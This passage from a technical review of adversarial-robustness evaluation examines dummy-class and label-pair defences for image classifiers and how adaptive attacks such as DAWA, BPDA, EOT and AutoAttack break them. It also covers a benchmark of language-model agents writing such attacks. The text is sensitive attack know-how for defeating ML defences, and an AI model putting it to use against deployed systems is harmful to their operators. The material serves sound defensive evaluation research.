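The 11.87-point gain over PGD training is five to six times the gain Gowal and colleagues got from a network with about five times as many parameters. TRADES barely benefited from adding dummy classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its training examples cluster around the decision boundary, which makes them poorly suited to a dummy class.

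There were also signs that the test attack was not working well. At a perturbation budget of 32/255, PGD training alone had 0.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD training with DUCAT had 6.74%. Wang, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence generalises to larger perturbations, but it would also happen if AutoAttack were using its larger budget to move inputs in the wrong direction.

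They gave the attacker all 2C logits but not the projection, because in their view white-box knowledge covers the network and its training data, and the projection is outside the network. They add that the defender can shuffle the dummy classes, so that the dummy of class k is not always number k + C. But a few clean images would reveal the pairs, because the second-largest output for a clean image of a cat is usually "dummy cat". A few clean images would also reveal CMT's Classmap.

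### What a standard attack counts as success

Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has reached these logits:

| Output | Logit |
|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 |
| dummy cat | 3.1 |
| dog | 2.5 |

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "cat", the true class, 2.5 for "dog" and 3.1 for "dummy cat". A standard attack subtracts the largest other logit from that of the true class and counts a negative difference as a success. Here the difference is 2.0 − 3.1 = −1.1, so the attack counts as successful. However, the system maps "dummy cat" back to "cat" and answers correctly. The attack has therefore failed, although "dog" is already ahead of "cat" and only 0.6 behind "dummy cat".

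Running the attack for more steps would not necessarily help the attacker. Increasing the cross-entropy loss on "cat" raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. Over these three logits, the probabilities of "cat", "dummy cat" and "dog" are 0.18, 0.53 and 0.29, so the attack raises "dummy cat" nearly twice as strongly as "dog". Further steps would therefore tend to strengthen "dummy cat", which helps the defender.

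### The DAWA re-test

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested DUCAT with an attack built around the answer that the system finally gives. The attack succeeds only when

max( Z_y , Z_y₊C ) − max{ Zᵢ : i ≠ y, y + C } < 0

In the example, this difference is 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6, so the attack must continue until the value for "dog", or any other output outside the pair, is higher than those for both "cat" and "dummy cat".

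To get there, DAWA raises a weighted sum of two losses:

w · L(Z/s, y) + (1 − w) · L(Z/s, y + C), with w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · (Z_y − Z_y₊C) ) )

The first loss pushes the image away from the real class, and the second pushes it away from the dummy class. The weight w gives more weight to the loss for whichever of these classes has the larger logit. Dividing by s, the gap between the two largest logits, keeps rounding errors from distorting the gradient when one output is much larger than the rest. The attack treats w and s as constants when it calculates the gradient.

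With c = 2, close to the value that worked best against PGD training with DUCAT, the example gives w = 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 0.10, so about nine tenths of the weight falls on the dummy class. With the logits divided by s = 0.6, the combined loss pushes "dummy cat" down with a strength of 0.25 and "dog" up with a strength of 0.24, and barely changes "cat". As the dummy class falls towards "cat", w moves towards one half and the attack begins to push both down.

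Yu and colleagues ran DAWA for 100 steps as a non-targeted attack. A longer version ran for 1,000 steps and also aimed at individual wrong classes, with any error counting as a success. Both used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Base method | Base alone, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA, 100 steps | With DUCAT, DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
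| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

All three defended networks score lower than the corresponding network without dummy classes, by 17.2 points for PGD training. The comparison combines two papers, because Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the base methods and Yu and colleagues tested only the versions with DUCAT. Still, AutoAttack uses the correct success condition for a network with ten ordinary outputs, so a better attack is unlikely to close a gap of that size. A chart in the DAWA paper gives somewhat different figures for PGD training with DUCAT, including 26.42% for the longer attack, which would widen the gap.

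The methods that had seemed to gain the most from DUCAT also lost the most. PGD training gained 11.9 points under AutoAttack but then lost 29.1 under the longer attack, while MART gained 3.5 and then lost 10.4. Yu and colleagues did not re-test TRADES. On CIFAR-100, PGD training with DUCAT fell from 25.20% to 10.55%, compared with 25.02% for PGD training alone.

Against PGD training with DUCAT, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the weighted loss and how much from the success condition. An evaluator could test this by replacing each pair of logits with the larger of the two and running AutoAttack on the resulting ten outputs, but Yu and colleagues do not report that test. They did try c = 100, which makes w put almost all the weight on the larger logit of the pair, and found the attack weaker than at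 moderate values of c.

DUCAT still improves clean accuracy in the re-test, so it could suit a service that is rarely attacked. Such a service could also use an undefended ResNet-18, which has a clean accuracy of about 95% and a robust accuracy near zero. If every error is equally harmful, PGD training with DUCAT is the best of the three options only when attacks make up between about 17% and 25% of inputs. The undefended network is best below that range, and PGD training alone is best above it.

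## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence, as Yu and colleagues did for DUCAT. The drop they found was not unusual. Two studies, from 2018 and 2020, together re-tested 22 published defences with adaptive attacks, and 20 did worse than their designers had reported.

### What the re-tests found

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training, one of them in Mądry and colleagues' version.

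"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three causes of gradient masking. Some defences include a step with no usable slope, or a calculation that loses numerical precision, so the gradient is missing or wrong. Others use randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Others use very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

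By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. The designers of 12 replied and confirmed the results. The first three rows below come from the 2018 study and the others from the 2020 study. All use an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except random resizing, which was tested on ImageNet.

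| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy in the re-test | What the new attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | gave a step function a usable slope |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | skipped the cleaning stage when calculating gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | averaged over the randomness |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | averaged the gradient over nearby images |
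| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed an unstable calculation and targeted each class |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | averaged over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, with its detector | 30% | 11% | used a separate loss for each target class |

The most common improvement, made in seven of the 13 cases from 2020, was to attack the complete system from input to final answer. Six attacks concentrated on the one or two components that mattered, and six used a different objective. In five cases the designers' loss did not measure success properly, and in five the search needed more steps or a different method. Tramèr and colleagues stress that their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Each extra term in a loss is another possible source of error, and a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails.

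Some defences also made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net had 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network reached 40% or more with adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained it against an attack too weak to find the worst perturbations.

### Writing down the claim

An evaluation begins with a falsifiable claim, which should include the dataset, the distance measure, the budget ε, the attacker's knowledge and the accuracy. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They argue that a claim is not meaningful if it limits the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because a defence that only slows the attack adds no robustness.

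The defender's claim may rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets two conditions for such a secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions if the defender publishes their distribution. A fixed random vector added to the outputs fails the second condition, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The Classmap also fails the second condition, because a few clean images reveal it.

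The claim also restricts anyone trying to break the defence. An example outside the stated budget may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim. If the claim covers only black-box attackers, the evaluator can vary the resources those attackers have. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) does this for nine defences to test whether a defence that fails against a white-box attacker still works against a weaker, adaptive attacker.

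### Running AutoAttack

The next step is to run a standard set of attacks, which finds many failures with little effort. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents one such set, AutoAttack, designed so that the evaluator has no settings to choose.

| Component | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | non-targeted PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
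| APGD, DLR loss | the same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps per class |
| FAB | looks for the smallest perturbation, with nine target classes | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, using scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss found so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image that produced that loss.

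The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with networks whose logits are very far apart. In its non-targeted form it is

DLR = −( Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the toy classifier the logits for cat, dog and truck were 2.9, 2.4 and 0.7, so the DLR loss is −0.5/2.2, or −0.23. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes none of the model's answers and leaves this value the same. But the probability of dog falls to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had an accuracy of 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with DLR.

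AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. For all but one of 49 models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. Every component failed badly on some model. The DLR version was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

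For models with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step. They leave out the FAB attack because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can stop them from fooling the model.

Even with that change, AutoAttack covers only part of what an adaptive attacker can do. It measures success from the logits it receives, so it cannot be applied directly to a system that rejects inputs, and it gives misleading results for defences that use dummy classes, as DAWA showed. It can also overestimate the robustness of a broken defence. It reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to 18.50%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced theirs to 0.16%.

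### Looking for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient and not because the network is robust.

| Sign | What should happen instead |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More steps should find at least as many errors |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker can do everything the other can |
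| An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | Every image can become an image of another class |
| Random noise finds errors that gradients miss | A gradient search should find them first |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Each larger budget includes all the smaller ones |

The published results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Accuracy was 80% under the designers' white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained network.

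The paper that introduced the error-correcting codes defence reports nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 and cites the downward slope of its graph as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy that high at ε = 0.5 is itself a sign of masking. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey square. The network gives that square a single label, which is correct for at most 10% of a test set with ten equal classes, so any higher accuracy means that the attack has failed.

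A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. A weak black-box test can also hide the second sign. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. The evaluator needs attacks that query the defended model directly.

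### Replacing parts that have no useful gradient

If a component blocks the gradient, the evaluator can often replace it for the purpose of calculating gradients. Athalye and colleagues call their method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a component g processes the image before the classifier f. The attack runs the real g to get the model's output, but uses the slope of a smooth substitute when it works backwards to the image. If g only cleans the image, so that g(x) is close to x, the simplest substitute is to pretend that g does nothing:

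∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the code the same, so the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp, and their attack reduced the accuracy of a model without adversarial training to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' attack. Such a substitute belongs only in the backward calculation. When they also used it in the forward calculation against some defences, the attack became much weaker or failed.

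BPDA needs a substitute that behaves like the original function. In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so changing the image by less than 0.1% can make the output jump. Instead of using BPDA, Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. For the error-correcting codes, they removed the functions added after the logits, because these only made the arithmetic unstable.

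### Averaging over randomness

A random component gives a different gradient each time, and a step that works for one draw may fail for the next. The attacker therefore follows the average:

∇ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ f_rᵢ(x)

Here r stands for the random draw. This method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT.

Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine defences from 2018, sets randomly chosen activations to zero, much as CMT's lock does with logits. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced its accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy at the larger ε stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

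Repeating an attack from many starting points does not replace averaging gradients, because each run still follows a noisy gradient. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, was 35% accurate under BPDA alone and 15% accurate when Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step.

The evaluator must also decide how to score a model that can give different answers for the same input. One randomised classifier misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, someone who submits the image 14 times has a better-than-even chance of getting at least one wrong answer without any attack. Anyone making a claim about such a system should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

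### Writing a loss that matches the decision

Even with a usable gradient, an attack can fail if it optimises the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if increasing it always makes the attack more successful. A simple check is whether an image that maximises the loss would fool the system.

Asymmetrical adversarial training failed this check. It trains one detector per class, and the detector for the class the classifier predicts must accept the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. That detector could be for a different class from the one the classifier predicted, and raising the truck detector's score does not help if the classifier predicts "dog". The replacement attack picks one wrong class, makes the classifier predict it, raises only that class's detector score, and repeats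 the process for the other eight wrong classes. With 5% of clean images rejected, this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Another detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change too much, or in an unusual way. PGD examples are suspicious because the network is too confident about them, and examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack because they lie too close to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by copying the logits of a genuine image x_t from another class:

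minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

The designers had reported that their detector detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected only 17% when the attack was designed with knowledge of the defence, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

### Counting errors and drawing the whole curve

The final score uses the worst result for each image across all the attacks. Before accepting this score, the evaluator should double the number of steps and add restarts. For asymmetrical adversarial training, increasing the search to 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that the search had nearly converged.

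The attack code also needs testing on a similar network with no defence. The designers of one defence left the sign function out of their PGD code. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a loss based on logits, though success rates with these two losses usually differ by a few points at most.

Robust accuracy at a single ε doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images that need a perturbation larger than ε, so one set of runs gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

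For each image, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool can find. The resulting curve is the "attack frontier", and they score a single attack or a combination by how close it comes:

optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

An attack's optimality is (R − A)/(R − A*), where A is the area under the attack's own curve, A* is the area under the frontier, and R is the clean accuracy times the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at ε = 0.1, then R is 0.09. With A* = 0.040 and A = 0.045, the optimality is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.040), or 0.9. To build a combination of attacks within a limited number of queries, the method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever extra queries bring the largest gain per query.

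The attack combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality under ℓ2 on 12 of 13 defences that had not been used to build them, with 4,000 queries compared with AutoAttack's maximum of 7,566. Under ℓ∞, they did so on up to 10 of the 13. Rankings based on AutoAttack depended heavily on ε. Changing ε from its standard value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under ℓ2.

These combinations give the evaluator more control over cost, but the frontier reflects only the attacks in the pool. An optimality of 1 means that no attack in the pool did better, and a better one may exist outside it. The attacks also count any change in which logit is largest as a success, so they would make the same mistake with dummy classes as AutoAttack did.

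### A test plan for label pairs

Neither the two re-test studies nor Croce and Hein included CMT. The near-zero success rates in CMT's grey-box test are an example of the third sign of masking. The steps above lead to a specific plan for testing it.

An evaluation should state the claim it tests. For example, the claim might be that on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker who knows everything except the current random draw can make the system accept a wrong label on at most 30% of images, while the system rejects at most 4% of clean images.

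The attacker can replace the lock with its average output, p(Z + Z′), where p is the chance that a class keeps its logit. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change their order, so the attacker can drop p and work with S = Z + Z′, without sampling and without knowing p.

Wang and colleagues keep p secret, but if the lock is random, an attacker can estimate it by submitting the same clean image repeatedly. If the image shows a cat and the list deletes "cat", another class scores highest and doesn't match the second output, so the system rejects the image. The system accepts it only when the list keeps "cat", which happens with probability p. An attacker who submits the image 100 times and sees it accepted 30 times would estimate p at about 0.3. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate of 3.92% with a working lock requires p to be at least 0.96, and at that value the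 lock rarely removes a gradient.

**Use a loss over every matching pair.** Let r(t) be the partner of class t. For each wrong class t, the attack maximises

m_t = min( S_t − max{Sᵢ : i ≠ t} , Z′_r(t) − max{Z′ᵢ : i ≠ r(t)} )

The first term is the lead of t in the main output, and the second is the lead of t's partner in the second output. The smaller of the two is positive exactly when the system, with the lock at its average, accepts the wrong label t. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong pairs, so five restarts of 100 steps for each pair take 4,500 gradients, which is practical for a network of this size.

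The joint loss that Wang and colleagues used is not consistent. Suppose the attacker wants the first output to be "dog" and the second to be its partner, "truck", and weights the two outputs equally. One image has probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.3 for truck, but the second output gives airplane 0.6. Another image has 0.51 for both dog and truck. The joint losses are 0.65 and 0.67, so minimising the loss favours the first image, which the system rejects, over the second, which it accepts.

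An attacker can copy the features of a genuine image. If an attacked picture of a cat produces the same values in the shared last hidden layer as a real picture of a dog, both outputs will be those for a dog, and the pair will match. This attack requires only the classifier, which the grey-box attacker already has, and not the Classmap or the parameters of the second output. Tramèr and colleagues note that features are harder to copy in adversarially trained networks, so the attack may need a larger perturbation.

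The test is worth repeating without gradients. A random search like Square Attack can maximise m_t directly from the two sets of scores. A decision-based attack can start from a genuine image of another class, which the system almost always accepts. That starting image already counts as a success, so the attack gives a distance for each image and cannot give a 0% success rate. If either method finds smaller perturbations than the gradient attack, the gradient attack needs more work.

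The grey-square test does not work for a system that can reject the square. But at ε = 1 the attacker can replace the whole image with a genuine one from another class, so nearly every attack should succeed. The final table should give the share of images for which any attack produced an accepted wrong label, the share rejected, and the share still classified correctly. Running the same tests on the network without its second output would show how much the label pairs add.

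The comparison with LID also needs repeating. Athalye and colleagues found that LID could not detect high-confidence examples even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it, yet LID did well in Wang and colleagues' comparison at κ = 40. The test examples Wang and colleagues used may have been unusually easy to detect, which would inflate CMT's score too.

### Letting an AI agent write the attack

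Each adaptive attack takes expert time, so *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can produce them instead. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A language-model agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

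Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. The paper gives two figures for the same agent on the real code, 6 of 51 and 9 of 51, and the lower one agrees with the paper's step-by-step results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 51 on the real code but only 13 of the exercises.

The agent worked in four stages, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it stopped.

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
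|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get a one-step attack to work | 13 |
| Get a many-step attack to work | 11 |

The largest group of failures came before any attack began, with the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. No model broke any of them, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. Masked gradients, which the agent never found a way to fix, caused some of the later failures.

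These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Many of their failures were in ordinary software work, which AI agents now do far better, so the scores probably understate what an attacker can automate today. Even the early agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough to run them on every new defence. But a failed run is no evidence that a defence is robust, especially if the agent never got the code to work.

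### Whether the standard is too strict

Some researchers think this kind of testing discourages work on defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper needs to break only one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to withstand many attackers on many datasets without losing accuracy or speed. Among the works cited by 16 overview papers on AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences.

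Defence papers are held to a higher standard of evidence than attack papers, mostly because they claim more. One working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, but a claim of robustness covers every attack within the perturbation budget. Designers can reduce the evidence they need by claiming less, for instance robustness only to transferred examples at a stated ε.

Zhang's counts are also not evidence that strict testing has driven defences out of the main machine-learning conferences. Defence papers outnumber attack papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the conferences that supplied the 22 re-tested defences. The balance is reversed at computer-vision conferences such as CVPR, which has 4.6 attack papers for each defence paper. Zhang has a stronger case in criticising attacks tested only under favourable conditions. An attack paper should have to state its assumptions as precisely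 as a defence paper does, and show that the attack works on a defence running at its intended settings.

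## Checking the defence against targeted attacks

Researchers disagree about whether targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, are harder to stop than attacks that accept any error. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* notes that Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker. Defining "harder to stop" precisely resolves much of the disagreement.

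### Robustness to any error covers every target

Let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the system answer with the wrong class t. A non-targeted attacker can use whichever class is nearest, so that attacker needs a perturbation of size

d = min over t ≠ y of d_t

Non-targeted attacks are harder to stop than targeted ones, in the sense that every targeted success is also a non-targeted success. If no perturbation up to ε causes an error, none causes a chosen error. The true robust accuracy against non-targeted attacks is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy against any targeted attack with the same ε.

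Suppose a classifier has two inputs and three classes, with logits A = 1, B = 2x₁ and C = x₂. The image is at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and its true class is A. The label changes to B once x₁ exceeds 0.5 and to C once x₂ exceeds 1.0, so the non-targeted distance is 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.7 can therefore cause an error but cannot make the classifier predict C.

The system now also has a detector that rejects every input the classifier labels B. (A real detector would have to be more selective, or the system could never answer B.) With an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, the loss on A is highest near (1.2, 0), where B has a logit of 2.4. A non-targeted attack on the classifier ends there, the system rejects the input, and the evaluator records the image as robust. An attack aimed at C ends at (0, 1.2), where C has a logit of 1.2 against 1 for A and 0 for B, so the system accepts the input and wrongly answers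 C.

The detector helped by raising the distance to an accepted error from 0.5 to 1.0, but the non-targeted test would have put no limit on the improvement. The formula for d still holds if d_t counts only answers that the system accepts. However, it describes the best possible attack, and an evaluator has only the result of a particular search. A measured non-targeted score therefore doesn't cover targeted attacks as the true score does.

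### Defences that depend on where attacks land

Wang and colleagues built CMT's Classmap from the classes in which non-targeted FGSM examples ended up. They reason that some wrong classes are close to an image, while others can be reached only with a larger perturbation budget. The Classmap therefore describes attacks that end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. A targeted attacker chooses the class, so the resulting examples don't have to follow the same pattern.

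With ten classes, there are 90 combinations of the two outputs in which the main output is wrong, and the Classmap accepts nine of them. An attack that only pushes the main output away from the true class reaches one of these nine only by chance. A targeted attacker selects one and optimises both outputs towards it, as in the joint-loss attack. This requires a larger perturbation, and a transfer test adds the difficulty that targeted examples transfer poorly.

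The grey-box test of CMT included targeted attacks, and none succeeded. This doesn't show that the label pairs withstand targeted attacks, because the near-zero success rates of the non-targeted attacks showed that the search itself was failing. CMT's design makes it vulnerable to attacks on chosen pairs, but the results in the table don't measure how vulnerable it is.

Dummy classes have a similar weakness, which has been measured. The attacked cat in the earlier example has logits of 2.0 for "cat", 3.1 for "dummy cat" and 2.5 for "dog". This already counts as a success for a non-targeted attack. An attack aimed at "dog" succeeds only when "dog" has the largest logit, and the system then answers "dog". The targeted attack's gradient raises the "dog" logit with a strength of 0.71 and lowers the "dummy cat" logit with a strength of 0.53. The attacker doesn't need to know which dummy belongs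 to which class.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested DUCAT against a targeted attack. They ran ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a randomly chosen real class as the target and compared it with the non-targeted version.

| Base method | Non-targeted, base alone | Non-targeted, with DUCAT | Random target, base alone | Random target, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.81% | 65.10% | 73.02% | 70.23% |
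| TRADES | 52.14% | 52.66% | 72.68% | 73.63% |
| MART | 53.61% | 58.42% | 70.48% | 73.87% |
| Consistency-AT | 53.20% | 66.83% | 74.26% | 72.41% |
| Average | 52.69% | 60.75% | 72.61% | 72.54% |

They point out that accuracy is higher under the targeted attack, and conclude that a real attacker would do better with a non-targeted one. That is correct for a single random target and ten steps. Comparing defended and undefended networks is more informative. DUCAT's average gain of 8.1 points disappears when the attack has a target, and the two base methods that had gained more than 13 points each lose between 1.9 and 2.8. Aiming at a randomly chosen dummy class gave nearly the same average accuracy, 72.45%.

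A real improvement in robustness should persist when the target changes, even if it becomes smaller. These results were thus an early warning of the later DAWA results, in which PGD training and Consistency-AT again lost the most. Obtaining them required no new attack, only an option that most attack software already has.

### Why trying every target finds more errors

Croce and Hein compared targeted and non-targeted attacks when they chose the components of AutoAttack. They gave the non-targeted attacks five random restarts and aimed the targeted ones in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.

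On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD for 35 of 36 networks, and targeted FAB gave a lower one than untargeted FAB for 29 of 32. For the 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the median difference between the two versions of APGD was about 2.7 points, and the largest was 12.5 points, from 48.41% to 35.93%. The one network on which targeted APGD did worse used k-winners-take-all, whose gradients help neither version much.

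The targeted runs used 900 gradient steps per image and the non-targeted runs used 500, so some of the difference could come from the extra computation. This can be checked for one network, which *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* introduced and separately tested with much longer attacks.

| Search | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, Croce and Hein | 500 | 62.03% |
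| Non-targeted, *Are Labels Required* | 4,000 | 61.10% |
| Nine targets, Croce and Hein | 900 | 56.27% |
| Nine targets, *Are Labels Required* | 36,000 | 56.30% |

Running the non-targeted attack for eight times as many steps lowered accuracy by less than one point, while 900 steps divided among nine targets lowered it by almost six. The two nine-target results differ by at most 0.03 points, even though one used forty times as many steps as the other. Extra computation therefore explains little of the gap between the non-targeted and nine-target attacks for this network.

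A non-targeted search can miss an error that is easy to reach. Suppose the true class A has a logit of 1, the wrong classes have logits B = 0.8 + 0.1x₁ and C = 2x₂, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. Many attacks work by increasing the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true class. At the origin the strongest wrong class is B, so such an attack moves along x₁ to (1, 0), where B has risen only to 0.9 and is still below A. C is still 0 there, so the attack never switches to x₂. An attack aimed at C moves directly along x₂, and C overtakes A at a distance of just 0.5.

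Random restarts solve the problem in two dimensions, because about a quarter of the starting points in the disc already have C ahead of B. They help much less on images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random point in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around it is typically only about 0.02 from the centre along any one direction, while this example needs a start about 0.4 along the right direction. An attack using cross-entropy would move towards C from the origin, because that loss takes all the wrong classes into account, but it fails in other cases, such as on networks with very large logits.

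*Are Labels Required* provides some direct evidence for this explanation. It examines four images on which the nine-target attack succeeded and the non-targeted attack failed after 20 restarts. The slices of the loss surface it shows were smooth, and much of the region around the image led the non-targeted search towards the same unsuccessful endpoint. A smooth surface usually counts as evidence against gradient masking, but the search still missed errors here. A gradient-free attack missed them too, leaving the network with an accuracy of 64.9%.

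FAB fits the explanation too. Its non-targeted version estimates the distance to every wrong class at each step, as DeepFool does, so it is less likely to pursue a poor choice of class. Switching to the targeted version gained less than one point on 17 of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks. But the non-targeted version needs a separate gradient for every class, which takes too much computation on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

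On MNIST, non-targeted APGD did better than the targeted version on six of nine networks, by up to 1.4 points. Random restarts may help more than choosing a target on that dataset, though Croce and Hein did not separate the two effects.

The choice of attack can also change which of two defences looks better. *Are Labels Required* includes a network trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Under a 20-step non-targeted attack, its accuracy was 58.04%, compared with 57.11% for a TRADES network of the same size. Under the nine-target attack, its accuracy fell to 48.99%, below the TRADES network's 52.58%.

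### Evidence that targeted attacks are weaker

The strongest opposing claim comes from the Target Training experiments. Lindqvist attacked undefended classifiers with one random target per image and found that every targeted attack was weaker than its non-targeted version.

| Attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 network | One random target | Non-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 46.4% | 17.6% |
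| PGD, 8/255 | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞, κ = 0 | 72.7% | 23.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% |

The FGSM and PGD rows are plausible, because both attacks have a fixed budget and a randomly chosen class is often too far away to reach within it. The two ℓ2 rows are implausible, because that attack normally reaches its target on an undefended network. At κ = 40 the network was more accurate under attack than on clean images, so the attack was probably not working as intended.

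Lindqvist used these results to justify non-targeted attacks for the main evaluation of Target Training. That choice favoured the defence, because non-targeted attacks that minimise distance stop at the nearby dummy class. A targeted attack that tries to get a picture of a frog classified as "truck" has to continue until "truck" scores higher than both "frog" and "dummy frog". If the network divides each class's probability evenly between its two outputs, this happens at the same point as in an ordinary network, so duplication should give no protection. Testing this prediction requires a targeted attack that works on the undefended network.

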